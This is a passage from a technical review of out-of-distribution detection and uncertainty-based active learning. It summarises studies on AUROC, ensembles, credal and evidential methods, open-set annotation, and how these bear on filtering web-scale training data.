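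For n labelled training examples and n test inputs, the guarantee has two parts. With high probability, the share of test inputs that Rejectron accepts and mislabels is at most ε, and so is the share that it would reject among honest inputs from the familiar distribution. Leaving out a very small term,

ε = √( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) )

The number d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible they are as a group. With d = 10 and a million examples, ε is about 2%. If d is a million, which is modest for a modern neural network, reaching the same 2% would take roughly 200 billion labelled examples. A better proof could not lower that requirement much, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some sets of classifiers no learner can do better than a constant times √(d/n).

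The adversary may choose the test inputs with full knowledge of h. It may also add training examples, provided that their labels are correct and the n honest examples remain. This would cover clean-label poisoning, at least when a perfect classifier is available. If the best available classifier errs on a share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η, which would be something like 10% when η is 1%.

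Rejectron guarantees correct labels, not OOD detection. It accepts an unfamiliar input if no alternative classifier gives it a different label, and this counts as a success under the guarantee when the label is right.

### Which assumptions hold for a web-scale pool

A developer who selects training data from the web can meet the requirement that learners in the one-at-a-time setting can't, because the whole pool is available before selection begins and unlabelled text is plentiful. If curators labelled a sample of documents as "keep" or "discard", a method like Rejectron could treat the pool as its test set and set aside the documents whose labels the sample doesn't determine. It would also tend to detect a large group of planted near-copies, which a score computed separately for each document can't do.

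The other assumptions are much harder to satisfy. The verdict on a document would have to depend only on the document, but curators disagree about the same document. Some classifier of limited flexibility would also have to reproduce the verdict almost perfectly. Next-token prediction, the task on which perplexity is based, is even further from meeting these conditions, because the same opening words can continue in many legitimate ways, with no single correct label.

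The ReLU theorem doesn't carry over directly to text either. It concerns inputs multiplied by a large number, which can't be done to a sentence, and current language models normalise and multiply their internal values in ways the proof doesn't cover. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a model to be confident about strange text, though it may still be confident. The favourable results for RBF kernels were for problems with one or two dimensions, and text has many more. The warning about large pools applies in full, because a bigger crawl contains more extreme documents. So does the warning about fixed thresholds, because a scorer trained on trillions of tokens may have little epistemic uncertainty left.

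Almost all of these results also assume a trusted sample of familiar data. Someone building a film-review classifier can assemble one, but a language model that scores web pages has usually learned from other web pages. Those include spam, plagiarism and perhaps planted text, so even a perfect OOD detector would not flag similar text.

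## Detection tests with labelled out-of-distribution examples

In a detection test, the experimenter trains a model on one dataset and takes the OOD examples from another, so they know which examples are OOD. They also have a trusted sample of familiar data, which someone filtering web pages rarely has. Even in these conditions, which are better than in most real pools, the uncertainty scores of ordinary image classifiers miss most OOD photographs at a commonly used threshold. Ensembles and related methods do better, but often by only a few hundredths on the usual measure.

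### How a detection test works

Suppose the familiar dataset is ImageNet and the other is a collection of close-up photographs of textures. The experimenter trains a classifier on ImageNet, then computes an uncertainty score for the textures and for some ImageNet photographs that the classifier never trained on. If the score works as a detector, the textures should score higher than the ImageNet photographs.

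AUROC measures how well the scores separate OOD images from familiar ones across all thresholds. If three familiar images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.4 and 0.9, there are six pairs of one familiar and one OOD image. The OOD image has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value below 0.5 means that the OOD image has the lower score in most pairs.

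A working filter needs a single threshold. FPR@95 (false positive rate) is the share of OOD examples that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar examples pass. A "positive" here is an example accepted as familiar, so a lower FPR@95 is better. A random score has an FPR@95 of 95%, because it lets through the same share of both groups.

A detector can have a fairly good AUROC but a poor FPR@95. If scores for in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.78 corresponds to an FPR@95 of about 71%, 0.90 to about 43%, and 0.96 to about 20%. Real scores fit this assumption only roughly, but the conversion helps in comparing papers that report different measures.

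The experimenter also chooses the OOD set, and this choice can determine which detector looks good. Li and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a model's internal representation of an image lies from the nearest class centre, adjusted for the spread of the features. They restricted it to the 32 directions along which features vary most across ImageNet and one OOD set. This improved detection of that set but made detection of two others significantly worse.

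Nobody in these tests adapts the OOD images to the detector, so a good result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an adversary who can adapt them. No model trains on the images that pass either, so the tests can't show whether an accepted OOD image would have done damage or a rejected one would have been useful.

### Ordinary image classifiers

Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with ImageNet as the familiar data and three OOD sets. ImageNet-OOD, the near-OOD set, contains photographs from a larger version of ImageNet, showing only kinds of object outside the thousand familiar classes. Textures is far OOD. iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals.

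FPR@95 is the share of OOD photographs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution photographs. Averaged over all models and OOD sets, it was 66.5% for least confidence and over 60% for predictive entropy and for two scores computed from the logits. Near OOD was harder to detect than far OOD, as expected. With least confidence, ResNet-18, a small network, accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD and 71% of Textures.

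These averages don't show why the scores fail, so Li and colleagues also looked at each kind of error separately. Human annotators had counted how many labels apply to each ImageNet photograph, and the models were much less certain about photographs with several labels than about other familiar ones. When Li and colleagues used only the photographs with several labels as the familiar group, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD fell to about 0.6, because label ambiguity had removed most of the scores' ability to separate the two groups.

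The opposite error occurred in the "striped" category of Textures. The models' uncertainty on stripes was indistinguishable from their uncertainty on ImageNet photographs, so every uncertainty score performed at about chance. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold would flag about the same share of both. A person would ordinarily judge these images to be far OOD, so looking very different from the training data doesn't guarantee a high uncertainty score.

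### Larger models and training on outliers

Larger models detect more OOD images. The largest model in the comparison, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, did clearly better than ResNet-18, but with least confidence as the score, it still accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD images and 48% of Textures images as in-distribution.

To estimate how much detection could improve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet from each OOD set using the models' internal features. This "oracle" is trained on labelled OOD examples, which a real detector doesn't have, so they treat its AUROC as an approximate ceiling for any score computed from those features. Even for the biggest model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05 below a perfect 1.0, though a non-linear classifier might get a little closer. The best practical score was well below the oracle's,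 so much of the error came from not knowing which features to use.

They also compared 54 models with different architectures and pretraining data. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy usually detected OOD images better, but above roughly 75% accuracy, the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best detectors of ImageNet-OOD had already trained on the larger ImageNet collection that its photographs come from. They had features for those objects, so the objects were not strictly unfamiliar to them. Prior exposure should make a perplexity filter worse at detection, because it lowers the perplexity score.

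Another remedy, outlier exposure, puts OOD examples into training on purpose. The usual loss on familiar images gets a second term, which rewards the network for spreading its probability evenly over all classes when it receives an outlier:

Loss = loss on familiar examples + α × loss against an even spread on outliers

Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with α at 0.5. Detection improved on most datasets of new classes, but not on MNIST digits, probably because digits look so unlike the natural photographs in the outlier set. When the familiar classes appeared in a different style or with blur and noise, the network's accuracy was more than 10% lower than after normal training. Outlier exposure trains a network to make less confident predictions on unusual images, even when they show familiar classes.

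Another test used a separate "anything else" class. A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of anything else. It then handled bottles and cans well, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Such a class could help a developer who wants to catch one known kind of bad data.

### A text classifier and some image likelihoods

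Li and colleagues ran one test on text, using BART, a language model fine-tuned on Multi-NLI. Multi-NLI is a collection of sentence pairs from sources such as fiction and conversation, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 96.3% of the time on familiar test data. The two OOD sets were SNLI, which has the same task but takes its sentences from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia.

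On SNLI, the FPR@95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for all four uncertainty scores, no better than random. On QNLI, the paper's table lists values between 83% and 88%, but its main text reports values above 92%. In either case, the scores failed to flag the large majority of the out-of-distribution examples.

The model's confidence on SNLI may be justified, because SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI and a model that has learned the task properly may answer correctly about captions too. The low detection rate on SNLI therefore counts less against the scores than it first appears. QNLI is a fairer test of whether the scores detect what the model doesn't know, because its task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and the three labels don't fit that task. The scores flagged somewhat more of the QNLI examples, but still fewer than one in five.

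These are classification scores, whereas a web filter uses perplexity. For images, Li and colleagues tested a score comparable to perplexity, the loss of a diffusion transformer trained to generate ImageNet photographs. It detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy texture images accurately, although it had never trained on any. A good generative model learns edges, surfaces and repetition, which are abundant in textures. By analogy, a language model that has learned English spelling and grammar could assign fairly low perplexity to an unfamiliar kind of document, as long as the document is well written.

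In another family of generative models, trained on photographs of faces, the weakest models detected CIFAR-10 images poorly. Detection improved as the models got better, then worsened again. Developers therefore can't assume that a better language model makes a better perplexity filter, though only a test on text could settle the question.

### Ensembles and credal sets

Each of the scores so far comes from a single network. Even Li and colleagues' experiment on epistemic uncertainty used an approximation for the last layer of one network. Results from ensembles of separately trained networks are more favourable.

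In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make the broader case for methods of this sort, arguing that a single probability distribution can't express ignorance. For example, the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a complete standard deck is 1/52. Someone might give the same figure for an unknown deck, which may contain jokers or duplicates, and the figure wouldn't show how little they know about the deck. They criticise Bayesian methods for losing this distinction by averaging over models. The criticism applies to the averaged prediction but less to BALD, which keeps the members' disagreement.

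Their preferred methods include credal sets. A credal set contains every probability distribution that is still considered plausible. One way to build it is to take an ensemble and record the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class. All distributions within those limits belong to the set. The uncertainty score is then

Credal score = highest entropy in the set − lowest entropy in the set

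Like BALD, it is 0.69 when two members are certain of different classes and zero when all members make the same prediction, so it doesn't flag the tractor either.

The two scores differ when only a few members disagree with the rest. Suppose there are two classes, and nine of ten members give the first a probability of 0.9 while the tenth gives it 0.5. BALD is only 0.04, because the tenth member barely changes the average. The credal score is 0.37, the same as if five members gave 0.5, because it depends only on the extremes. A credal score therefore rises more than BALD when only one network in ten is uncertain about an unusual input.

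On CIFAR-10, Manchingal and colleagues found that four methods of this type detected OOD images better and more consistently than two Bayesian methods and two kinds of ensemble. This result covers only one well-known dataset and comes from a position paper that argues for these methods. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package for uncertainty methods and a broader benchmark of more than twenty of them. The benchmark used a mid-sized network, ResNet-50, for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and averaged three runs. The near-OOD sets for ImageNet were SSB-hard, whose classes are easy to confuse with familiar ones, and NINCO, whose makers inspected all 5,879 images to ensure that none contained a familiar object. The far-OOD sets were iNaturalist and Textures. The table gives the AUROC for a selection of methods.

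| Method | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation (Bayesian) | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.951 |
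| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network (evidential) | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

The ensemble improved on the single network by 0.041 for ImageNet and 0.016 for CIFAR-10 on far OOD, but by only 0.006 for ImageNet on near OOD. The ImageNet members all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in further training, so a more varied ensemble might have improved more.

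The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the ensemble and changes only the score, so its advantage of 0.008 to 0.024 requires no extra training. Training the ensemble on ImageNet takes roughly 25 hours, compared with 3 for a single network. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits of one trained network by a constant, achieves part of the improvement with much less computation. On ImageNet, it reached 0.788 for near OOD and 0.803 for far OOD.

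Not every credal method does well, however. Two others scored below the single network on ImageNet in both columns. A version of the ensemble that needs less compute, in which ten members share all but the last layer, had an AUROC of 0.50 on CIFAR-10 for both near and far OOD. Its members all use the same features, so their predictions differ little when those features are misleading.

On ImageNet, these results are close to those of Li and colleagues, although they look much better. By the bell-curve conversion, the single network's 0.78 corresponds to an FPR@95 of about 71%, compared with the average of 66.5% that Li and colleagues measured for least confidence. The best far-OOD result, 0.828, corresponds to about 62%. A filter using the best method would catch about three-quarters of far-OOD images only on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs.

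### Evidential networks

Evidential methods are designed to estimate epistemic uncertainty with one pass through a single network. The network outputs a positive number α(c) for each class, which works like a count of similar training examples. Each class's probability is its share of the total, and a larger total means more evidence. With K classes, the epistemic uncertainty is K divided by the total. For three classes, counts of (98, 1, 1) give an uncertainty of 0.03, and counts of (1, 1, 1) give the maximum, 1.

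Evidential methods would be ideal for a data filter, since they need no ensemble and are meant to distinguish inputs that resemble many training examples from inputs that resemble none. But training only on familiar images doesn't teach a network to output low evidence counts for unfamiliar ones. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues found evidential methods among the worst detectors. The posterior network estimates how densely each class fills the space of internal features, so it should give almost no evidence to inputs far from every class, but it was close to chance on ImageNet. A related method had an AUROC of 0.256 on near OOD and 0.220 on far OOD for CIFAR-10, so it usually assigned more uncertainty to the familiar images. However, evidential deep learning did better than dropout on near OOD for CIFAR-10.

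### The best detector may be a poor selector

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) compares three measures of disagreement between ensemble members. The first is mutual information, which BALD computes. The second is the average squared distance between the members' probabilities and their mean. The third considers only how each member's top class compares with the top class of the averaged prediction, and it is zero whenever all members favour the same class.

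They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and obtained multiple predictions using a five-model ensemble, dropout or a Laplace approximation. Mutual information separated familiar from out-of-distribution images best in every combination, but it beat squared distance by at most 0.013 AUROC. The third score did much worse. The AUROC values with the ensemble were as follows.

| OOD set | Mutual information | Squared distance | Top choice only |
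|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (far) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (far) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

A likely reason is that the third score doesn't take into account how confident the members are. If one member gives "horse" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.4, but both rank it first, the score is zero even though their probabilities differ widely.

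Yet this score was the best for active learning on ordinary image pools, where it reached a given accuracy with the fewest labels. Hofman and colleagues explain that a label is most useful when the members disagree about what it will be, and that taking other kinds of disagreement into account makes the selection worse. A score can thus be good at choosing training data because it ignores differences that would help detect an OOD input, so using one score for both tasks requires a compromise.

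Hofman and colleagues caution that mutual information's lead may depend on how the OOD sets were built, citing Li and colleagues. They also compare mutual information only with other measures of disagreement, so their results don't establish that it beats plain entropy. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) reports identical CIFAR-10 figures, but it is an earlier version of the same work and adds no independent support.

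### When bad documents are rare

Detection tests usually contain many OOD examples. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues cut the larger of the in-distribution and OOD test sets to the size of the smaller, so that half of all examples are OOD. This proportion doesn't affect AUROC, but it does affect how likely a flagged example is to be OOD.

Imagine a pool of a million documents, of which 1,000 are bad. A detector catches 80% of the bad ones and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others, which means an FPR@95 of 20%, or an AUROC of about 0.96 by the bell-curve conversion. That is better than any ImageNet result above. The detector flags

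- 80% of 1,000 bad documents = 800
- 5% of 999,000 good documents = 49,950

The detector raises 50,750 flags, of which 800, or 1.6%, are correct. In a test set with equal numbers of good and bad documents, about 94% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct in the large pool, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%. Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 shows whether a detector can reach that rate.

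With the average FPR@95 that Li and colleagues found for least confidence, the detector would flag about 50,000 documents, of which only 335 would be bad. With BART's least-confidence result on SNLI, it would catch 44 bad documents, slightly fewer than random flagging would.

Whether a precision of 1.6% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged documents. It is far too low to justify accusing anyone of tampering, and checking 50,750 documents by hand would be a large job. A web filter that discards them works fairly well, leaving 200 bad documents among 949,250 and reducing their share from 0.1% to 0.02%. But it also discards almost 50,000 good documents, probably the more unusual ones. An active learner that uses the same score instead sends the flagged documents for labelling first, so bad documents are about sixteen times as common in its selection as in the pool.

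## Active learning from pools with irrelevant or unlearnable examples

In active learning, an example that has high uncertainty but isn't useful wastes part of the labelling budget. In several experiments with mixed pools, this happened so often that random selection worked at least as well as uncertainty-based selection.

### Questions that the models could not learn

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested active learning on visual question answering, in which a model receives a photograph and a question about it and picks an answer from a fixed list. They used VQA-2, which has about 400,000 questions written by people, and GQA, which has about 900,000 synthetic ones. They also made two small datasets from VQA-2, because most earlier successes with active learning had come from small tasks such as digit recognition. One had about 5,000 questions whose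 answers were all among 20 sports, and the other had roughly 4,000 questions about 20 foods.

Each run started with between 5% and 50% of the pool labelled. In each round, a simulated annotator labelled another 10% and the model was retrained. The five models ranged from logistic regression to LXMERT, a large transformer pretrained on pictures with text. The eight selection strategies were random selection, least confidence, entropy, entropy averaged over dropout passes, BALD, and three versions of core-set selection, which picks examples whose internal representations are far from those of all labelled examples.

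No strategy reliably beat random selection on any of the four datasets. On the sports questions, least confidence had a slight advantage with one model, but with LXMERT every strategy did worse than random. Random selection still did better on VQA-2 when half the pool was labelled from the start, so small starting sets did not explain the poor results. In that experiment, labelling the other 200,000 questions raised accuracy by only 2%, which suggested a problem with the questions themselves.

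Karamcheti and colleagues drew dataset maps. They trained a model on the whole labelled pool and, after each pass through the data, recorded the probability it gave to each question's correct answer. The map plots the average of each question's probabilities against their standard deviation. A question whose correct answer gets 0.2, then 0.5, then 0.9 has an average of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so the model is learning it. A question whose correct answer stays near 0.02 has a low average and a standard deviation close to zero.

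The models never learned between 25% and 30% of the examples in VQA-2 and similar datasets, even with the answers in the training data. Earlier researchers had attributed such examples to labelling errors, but Karamcheti and colleagues found too few errors to account for so many. They inspected a random sample of 100 and found that every question belonged to a recognisable group. In VQA-2, some questions required reading text in the picture, such as the first word on a black car, and others required outside knowledge. In GQA, some were underspecified ("What is on the shelf?", when the shelf holds several objects) and others required a long chain of reasoning.

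They call these groups collective outliers, meaning examples that differ from the rest of the data but resemble one another. Lowering the scores of isolated examples, the correction Settles discusses, would do little against them, because a question about lettering resembles thousands of others. The active learning strategies picked a large proportion of these questions in the early rounds and moved to easier ones only when few were left. Random selection picked them in proportion to their share of the pool.

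BALD did no better, although it should ignore ambiguous questions. A question about lettering has a clear answer, but different dropout passes may disagree on it. BALD treats that disagreement as something a label would resolve because it assumes the model can fit the answer, which these models could not do.

Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the suspected outliers and reran the experiments. They multiplied each example's average probability by its spread and discarded the examples with the lowest products. With half the pool gone, active learning was up to two to three times as sample-efficient as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they discarded 25%, and smaller still at 10%. This is good evidence that the outliers were largely responsible, although the experiment does not isolate them perfectly. If outliers made up at most 30% of the pool, at least two-fifths of the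 examples in the discarded half were not outliers.

Nobody could use this procedure to clean a real pool, because the map requires a label for every example. Karamcheti and colleagues present it only as a tool for analysis. Whether a question is unlearnable also depends on the model. The questions about lettering would be ordinary examples for a network that can read, and possibly good ones to label.

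### Pools that contain unwanted classes

The questions about lettering were part of the task, but in open-set active learning the pool also contains examples from classes the developer does not want, such as photographs of birds in a pool for a mammal classifier. The annotator marks each of these examples as "unknown", which costs as much as any other label.

Researchers build such pools from standard image collections by declaring some classes known and the rest unknown. In one common version, 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 are known. The experiment starts with 800 labelled images, 8% of those in the known classes. This leaves a pool of 49,200 images, 9,200 of them from known classes. Each round then sends 1,500 images to the annotator. Query precision is the share of these images that belong to known classes. Random selection would start with a precision of about 19%.

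Ordinary uncertainty scores do badly on these pools. *Revisiting Unknowns* (Zong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of dataset and number of known classes. In eight of them, after ten rounds, a classifier trained on the images it was least confident about was less accurate on the known classes than one trained on random images. *SAMOSA* (Kim, Khanna and Agiollo, 2025) found much the same with a somewhat different set-up. Selecting by entropy gave lower accuracy than random selection in eight of nine cases, and selecting by least confidence did so in all nine, though once by only 0.01 points. With 40 known classes in CIFAR-100, least confidence reached 54.3% accuracy and random selection 66.2%.

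The obvious explanation is that the uncertain images are disproportionately unknown ones. Lyu and Beksi (2026) tested this in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* by removing or replacing parts of their method. The method first filters out images that are probably unknown, then ranks the rest by a score based mainly on entropy. Without the filter, it did worse than random selection on CIFAR-100. With the filter and plain entropy in place of their ranking, it did much better than random. Entropy is therefore a reasonable guide to which known images are worth labelling, provided something else has removed most of the unknown ones. They saw the same pattern with three-dimensional models of objects.

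### A selection can be full of unknowns and still miss most of them

These results suggest that unknown classes get high uncertainty, which seems to conflict with the detection tests, where most OOD images received scores low enough to pass as familiar.

An invented example shows how both can be true. A pool has 10,000 images, of which 4,000 are unknown, and an active learner selects the 500 with the highest uncertainty.

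| | Unknown | Known | Share unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% |
| 500 most uncertain | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Remaining images | 3,700 | 5,800 | 39% |

Unknown images make up 60% of the 500 selected by uncertainty, compared with 40% of the pool. A random 500 would have contained about 300 known images instead of 200, so the active learner gets a third fewer usable labels. Random selection therefore works better unless the 200 known images are much more instructive than average.

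Suppose that a developer uses the same ranking as a filter and discards those 500 images. The filter has flagged 300 of the 4,000 unknown images and missed the other 92.5%, so the unknown share of the pool falls only from 40% to 39%. Anyone who looked only at the flagged images might conclude that the score was good at finding unknowns.

Coverage is low partly because 500 flags can cover at most 12.5% of the 4,000 unknown images. But flagging more images can still miss most of them. Li and colleagues measured an average FPR@95 of 66.5% for least confidence. At that rate, a threshold that flags 5% of the known images would flag 300 known images and 1,340 unknown ones. The flagged images would be 82% unknown, but two-thirds of all the unknown images would go unflagged.

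An active learner depends on the top of the uncertainty ranking, but a filter also depends on where the remaining unknown images rank. *Rethinking Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty for Active Open-Set Annotation* (Zong and Huang, 2025) provides some evidence about the bottom of the ranking. One of its baselines selects the images with the lowest entropy, which should be mostly known if unknown images generally have high entropy. The baseline's query precision was close to that of random selection, so the most confident predictions apparently included about as many unknown images as expected by chance.

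An annotator would mark all 300 unknown images in the selection as unknown, so the images would only waste the annotator's effort, but an automatic selection loop such as LEAD would add them to the training set.

### Filtering first, then selecting by uncertainty

Zong and Huang's own method, EAOA, puts the annotator's "unknown" marks to use. Each round has five steps:

1. Train two networks. The target classifier learns only the known classes. The detector learns the same classes plus an extra one, "unknown", from images that the annotator rejected in earlier rounds.
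2. Use the detector to score how likely each pool image is to be unknown.
3. Keep the images with the lowest scores as candidates. Their number is k times the batch size, and k starts at 5, so a batch of 1,500 means 7,500 candidates.
4. Rank the candidates by the target classifier's uncertainty, and send the top 1,500 to the annotator.
5. Compare the query precision with a target of 60%. If it is more than 5 percentage points too high, raise k by 1. If it is more than 5 points too low, lower k by 1.

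The last step controls a trade-off between having more candidates to rank by uncertainty and letting in more unknown images. If 1,020 of the 1,500 images turn out to be known, the precision is 68% and k rises to 6, so the next round has 9,000 candidates. At k = 1, there would be only 1,500 candidates, and all of them would be selected regardless of uncertainty.

Zong and Huang call the score in the second step epistemic uncertainty. If u is the detector's logit for "unknown" and f(c) its logit for known class c, the score is

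Epistemic score = ln(1 + exp(u)) − ln Σ exp(f(c))

with the sum running over the known classes. It is high when the evidence for "unknown" outweighs the evidence for all the known classes together. They combine it with a second estimate, in which each labelled image points to its 250 nearest neighbours in the pool. A pool image that gets most of its pointers from rejected images counts as more likely to be unknown. Despite the name, this is a very different quantity from the disagreement that BALD measures, since it comes from a network that has trained on examples of what to reject.

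The score in the fourth step, which they call aleatoric uncertainty, is more familiar than it looks. They define it through the target classifier's logits:

Aleatoric score = ln(Σ exp(f(c)) − exp(f(top))) − ln Σ exp(f(c))

Here f(top) is the highest logit. Dividing exp(f(top)) by the sum gives p1, the highest class probability, so the expression equals ln(1 − p1). This is the logarithm of the least-confidence score, so it ranks images in the same order. Apart from rescaling to between 0 and 1, EAOA is therefore least-confidence selection from a filtered pool.

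Zong and colleagues compared EAOA with their newer method, E²OAL. The table gives the final accuracy on the known classes, in percent, averaged over three runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and known classes | Random | Least confidence | EAOA | E²OAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 10 | 94.5 | 95.7 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 of 10 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 95.9 | 97.5 |
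| CIFAR-10, 4 of 10 | 87.2 | 83.6 | 93.1 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 of 100 | 64.5 | 62.3 | 74.6 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 30 of 100 | 58.5 | 53.5 | 67.1 | 72.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 40 of 100 | 55.5 | 50.8 | 63.5 | 68.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 | 47.9 | 45.8 | 62.3 | 68.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 30 of 200 | 46.0 | 43.4 | 57.3 | 64.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 40 of 200 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 53.3 | 57.1 |

EAOA beat plain least confidence by 1.5 to 17.9 points. It also had higher query precision, while least confidence tended to pick too many unknown images. EAOA did not always reach its 60% precision target. Zong and colleagues found that its precision was low in the early rounds and fluctuated, especially with 20 known classes in CIFAR-100, because k can change by only 1 per round. E²OAL stayed closer to the target.

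Most of EAOA's advantage comes from the filter. When Zong and colleagues selected images by EAOA's aleatoric score alone, the results were within 0.7 points of plain uncertainty selection on all three datasets, as expected from the algebra. They also ran E²OAL with only its filter, selecting the images most likely to belong to known classes regardless of how informative they were. This reached 72.0% on CIFAR-100 with 30 known classes, compared with 72.1% for the full method, and 61.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 64.0%.

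In a test of the E²OAL filter with 20 known classes in CIFAR-100, the 15,000 images selected over ten rounds included 7,934 from known classes, or about 86% of those in the pool. Random selection would have found around 2,800. The filter separated known from unknown classes far better than the usual uncertainty scores do in detection tests, but unlike those scores, it could use thousands of examples that an annotator had supplied of the classes it was meant to reject.

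### Some unknown examples improve training

*Meta-Query-Net* (2022), an open-set method, treated every unknown image as useless for training. The paper lists this as a limitation, because other studies had reported that OOD examples can help a model generalise. The newer methods provide more evidence that OOD examples can help.

E²OAL trains on the rejected images as well as the known ones. It sorts the rejected images into provisional classes, using features from a separate pretrained network, and adds a second set of outputs to the classifier that covers both the known and the provisional classes. When Zong and colleagues trained the final classifier without the rejected images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 20 known classes fell from 82.2% to 75.9%. Across the nine cases in their table, the drop was between 1.4 and 6.3 points. This may be because learning to tell many kinds of object apart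 gives the network features that also help with the known classes.

In a preliminary experiment, Zong and colleagues found that giving the network the true classes of the rejected images consistently improved its accuracy on the known classes. Putting all the rejected images into a single "unknown" class usually helped too, but less, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Kim and colleagues question whether query precision is a good goal. Their method, SAMOSA, trains one network in the standard way and another with sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant of training meant to make networks more robust. It rejects images that either network classifies as unknown, then selects those on which the two networks' class probabilities differ most. These tend to be atypical members of their class, such as kayaks among the ships in CIFAR-10. Kim and colleagues found that many atypical images were confidently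 misclassified, so selection by entropy misses them.

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues divided the candidates into ten groups, from the most typical to the most atypical, and trained a classifier on images from each. Accuracy rose as the images became more atypical, while precision fell, so a batch with more unknown images could produce a better classifier. When they replaced the unknown images in the batch with random unknown images, accuracy dropped noticeably, probably because unknown images close to the known classes help the filter learn where the boundary lies.

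Developers sometimes want to keep an unknown class once they have seen it. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Filtering and Data Discovery Active Learning* (2025) describes a version of the problem in which the system should discover new classes as well as reject irrelevant ones. It looks for new classes in near-OOD data and discards far-OOD data. For a film-review classifier, this would mean keeping book reviews and discarding recipes. The rule is convenient because near-OOD examples are also the ones a filter is most likely to let through. But similarity is only a rough guide to relevance, and a developer who wanted only film reviews would discard the book reviews too.

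All of these methods depend on someone marking unwanted examples correctly. Kim and colleagues simulated a careless annotator by flipping 5% of the labels in each round. With 40 known classes in CIFAR-100, SAMOSA's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 69.9%. The accuracy of LfOSA, an older method that selects the images its detector most strongly classifies as known, fell from 70.0% to 62.0%. The experiments also take their unknown images from the same datasets as the known ones and include no images altered to get past the filter.

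### When every unfamiliar example is wanted

Uncertainty can also fail as a guide when the pool contains no unwanted classes. In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a pool in which every example was unfamiliar and relevant. Their networks predicted properties of materials, including formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). They removed all compounds containing fluorine from the training data, then used most of those compounds as the pool and kept 20% for testing.

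A network trained without fluorine had an average error of 0.036 electronvolts per atom on familiar compounds and 1.091 on fluorine compounds, about thirty times as much. Dale and colleagues chose iron for comparison because networks generalise to it much better than to fluorine. When they left iron out instead, the error was 0.037 on familiar compounds and only 0.064 on iron compounds.

They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of predictions from an ensemble of five networks. Starting with 5% of the fluorine pool, they added the most uncertain compounds to the training data and compared the results with random additions. Random selection did as well or better until about 20% of the pool was in the training set. When they instead estimated uncertainty from slightly altered copies of a single network, random selection did as well or better until about 50%. For iron, selecting with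 the five-network estimate was consistently slightly better than random selection, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The result doesn't seem to depend on using a neural network. Dale and colleagues repeated the experiment with random forests and XGBoost, both based on decision trees, and random selection again did as well as uncertainty-based selection or better. For another property, the band gap, none of their uncertainty estimates beat random selection for fluorine.

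Calibration adjusts uncertainty estimates to match the size of the model's actual errors. Dale and colleagues tried two calibration methods, both fitted to errors on familiar compounds. The first multiplies the uncertainties by a correction factor. This can make error bars more realistic, but it can't do much for active learning because it doesn't change their ranking. If three compounds have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, tripling them gives 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, and the third compound is still selected first. In the experiments, the rescaled uncertainties gave almost the same results as the originals.

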